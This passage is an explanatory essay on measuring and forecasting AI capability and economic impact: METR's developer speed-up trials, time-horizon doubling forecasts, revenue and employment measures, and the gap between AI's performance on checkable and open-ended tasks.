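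METR ran such a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterward they still believed it had.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected results from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

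METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

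METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

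Both groups reached the same result, so the hours don't depend on the scale used for running time. But the hours may exaggerate the practical difference. If the Opus 4.6 group made most of its progress early, a small advantage in the result would save several hours. The task also suits current models because a computer can check the score.

These gains can be compared only roughly with the capability scales. Between the first two trials, the time horizon of leading models rose fivefold, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Among developers who took part in both trials, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a 1.45-fold gain in speed. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6. If the trends held, the horizon doubled about once in that time and Epoch's index rose by about 5 points, compared with the pilot's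 1.8-fold speed-up.

A simple example shows why speed may grow more slowly than the horizon. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the person starts again from scratch. When the AI succeeds with probability p, the average time is

1 + 4(1 − p) hours

At a success rate below 25%, using the AI takes more time than it saves, which is one way a capable system can slow an expert down. At 50%, the person works 1.33 times as fast as without AI. With METR's typical slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on this task from 50% to 65% and the speed to 1.65 times, an increase of only a quarter. Even a perfect system could not make the person more than four times as fast unless checking also became quicker or unnecessary.

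People also change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. For example, a researcher might spend 36 hours a week writing and 4 making charts. If AI makes charts ten times as quickly, the same work takes 36.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. If the researcher then switches to 20 hours of writing and 20 of charts, the new week's output would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5. But if most of the extra charts are worth little, the value of the week's work may barely change. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt so large an effect.

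Speed-ups inside AI companies are also hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations had access to this evidence and were still quite uncertain how to interpret it.

### Revenue, prices and jobs

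Economic measures seem to avoid the problem of choosing which abilities count. The price customers are willing to pay reflects how much they value accuracy, speed and convenience, and a dollar is the same unit whether AI earns it by writing software or drawing floor plans. Researchers could also use revenue to test Altman's claim that the value of intelligence grows fast enough to justify exponentially growing investment, and employment data to see whether companies trust AI with whole jobs.

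Revenue, however, excludes any benefit beyond the price paid. If a customer would pay $500 for a report and an AI system produces it for $5, revenue includes only $5 of the $500 benefit. Revenue can even fall while use grows. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. If customers bought ten times as much of the same service at a thirteenth of the price, revenue would fall by 23%.

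Adoption has the opposite effect, because sales would rise with use even if models stopped improving. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Spending by AI companies is also a poor substitute for revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annualized rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an input, and this roughly 90-fold rise reflects what the company and its investors expect to earn later.

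So far the gains hardly show in most companies' accounts. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Competition could explain the margins, since companies that all cut costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. Companies may also need years to reorganize before new tools raise output. The figures are evidence against a large general boost to business by autumn 2026, but not against rapid progress in the models.

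Another reason for the delay, according to Hong and colleagues, is that output meeting 65% of an employer's requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Much of the economic effect may therefore come only as models meet employers' standards on one task after another. Employment would lag further, because most jobs combine many tasks and companies may respond to cheaper work by ordering more of it. Job losses can also have causes unrelated to AI.

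### From horizons to dates

By the time AI changes employment or profits, it may be too late to prepare, so forecasters need a measure that changes earlier. The Remote Labor Index would not have shown the progress made between 2019 and 2023, because models from both years would have scored close to zero. METR's time horizon rose from 2 seconds to 4 minutes over the same period.

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon H that an AI system would need for some job. If today's horizon is h and it doubles every d months, the wait is

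d · log₂(H/h)

Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Required horizon | Doublings | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 39 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

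Because the formula uses a logarithm, even fairly large errors in the scale have a limited effect on the date. At the faster pace, a tenfold error in the required horizon moves the date by a year. The date depends more on the doubling time and on the assumption that it will stay constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 32-month wait would shrink to 22 months.

Forecasting does not require a scale with equal intervals either. Extending Epoch's index in a straight line at 14 points a year, and counting 5 points as one doubling of the time horizon, gives 2.8 doublings a year. METR's latest trend gives 3.3. The two scales lead to similar dates, even though progress is linear on one and exponential on the other. A forecaster needs a trend that continues and a correct threshold, and neither scale provides the threshold.

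The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a version of this method. It extended METR's trend to a horizon at which it thought AI could do all the coding in AI research, and allowed for AI speeding up the research along the way. In December 2025 it replaced this with the AI Futures Model, whose forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later, mainly because it included smaller speed-ups from AI systems that could automate only part of the work. In the new model, research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running, is also a separate ability from coding. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of METR's researchers later published a simplified version that forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

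These changes address a weakness in the horizon method. A coding horizon of ten years would not guarantee good judgment about research. METR's trials are meant to measure the size of the early speed-ups, but their results are still too uncertain to narrow the range of dates much.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, scales built from easily verified tasks will increasingly overstate what AI can do on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how people and organizations change than on capability, so even a perfect capability scale would predict economic effects poorly.

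The gap can be wide when AI systems do research. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Agents show a similar weakness on METR's judgment tasks.

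But AI systems are also getting better at open-ended work. Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of designs, animations and other work that a computer can't easily mark, and the best score on it more than doubled between June and November 2026. Fable 5.2 also did much better on Epoch's tasks than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable.

Whether the gap between AI's success on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing depends partly on the scale. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 80% to 95% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 20% to 50%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 45, but in log-odds it grows slightly, from 2.8 to 2.9. A better test would measure how many months pass between AI reaching a professional standard on checkable work and reaching it on open-ended work of the same kind, which requires only a threshold for each. The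 gap is well established, but present evidence does not establish that it is growing.

### Matching the scale to the decision

The logarithm of METR's time horizon has the best forecasting record, because it followed a regular trend through years when AI could do almost no paid work. Epoch's index tracks it closely and covers more subjects, so it is better for a quick comparison of general-purpose models. Neither is reliable enough for choosing between two leading models for a particular job. Epoch's experience with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that an employer would learn more by testing the models on a dozen of its own tasks and grading the results to its usual standard.

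Of these measures, the Remote Labor Index most directly tracks how much freelance work AI can take over, at least until its best scores approach 100%. Where people and AI work together, the hours needed to reach a fixed result are more informative, but METR's 1.8-fold figure comes from a pilot on a single task. Elo ratings remain the natural choice where the outcome is itself a contest. Only economic data can measure AI's total effect on the economy, and they will become available later than the other measures.
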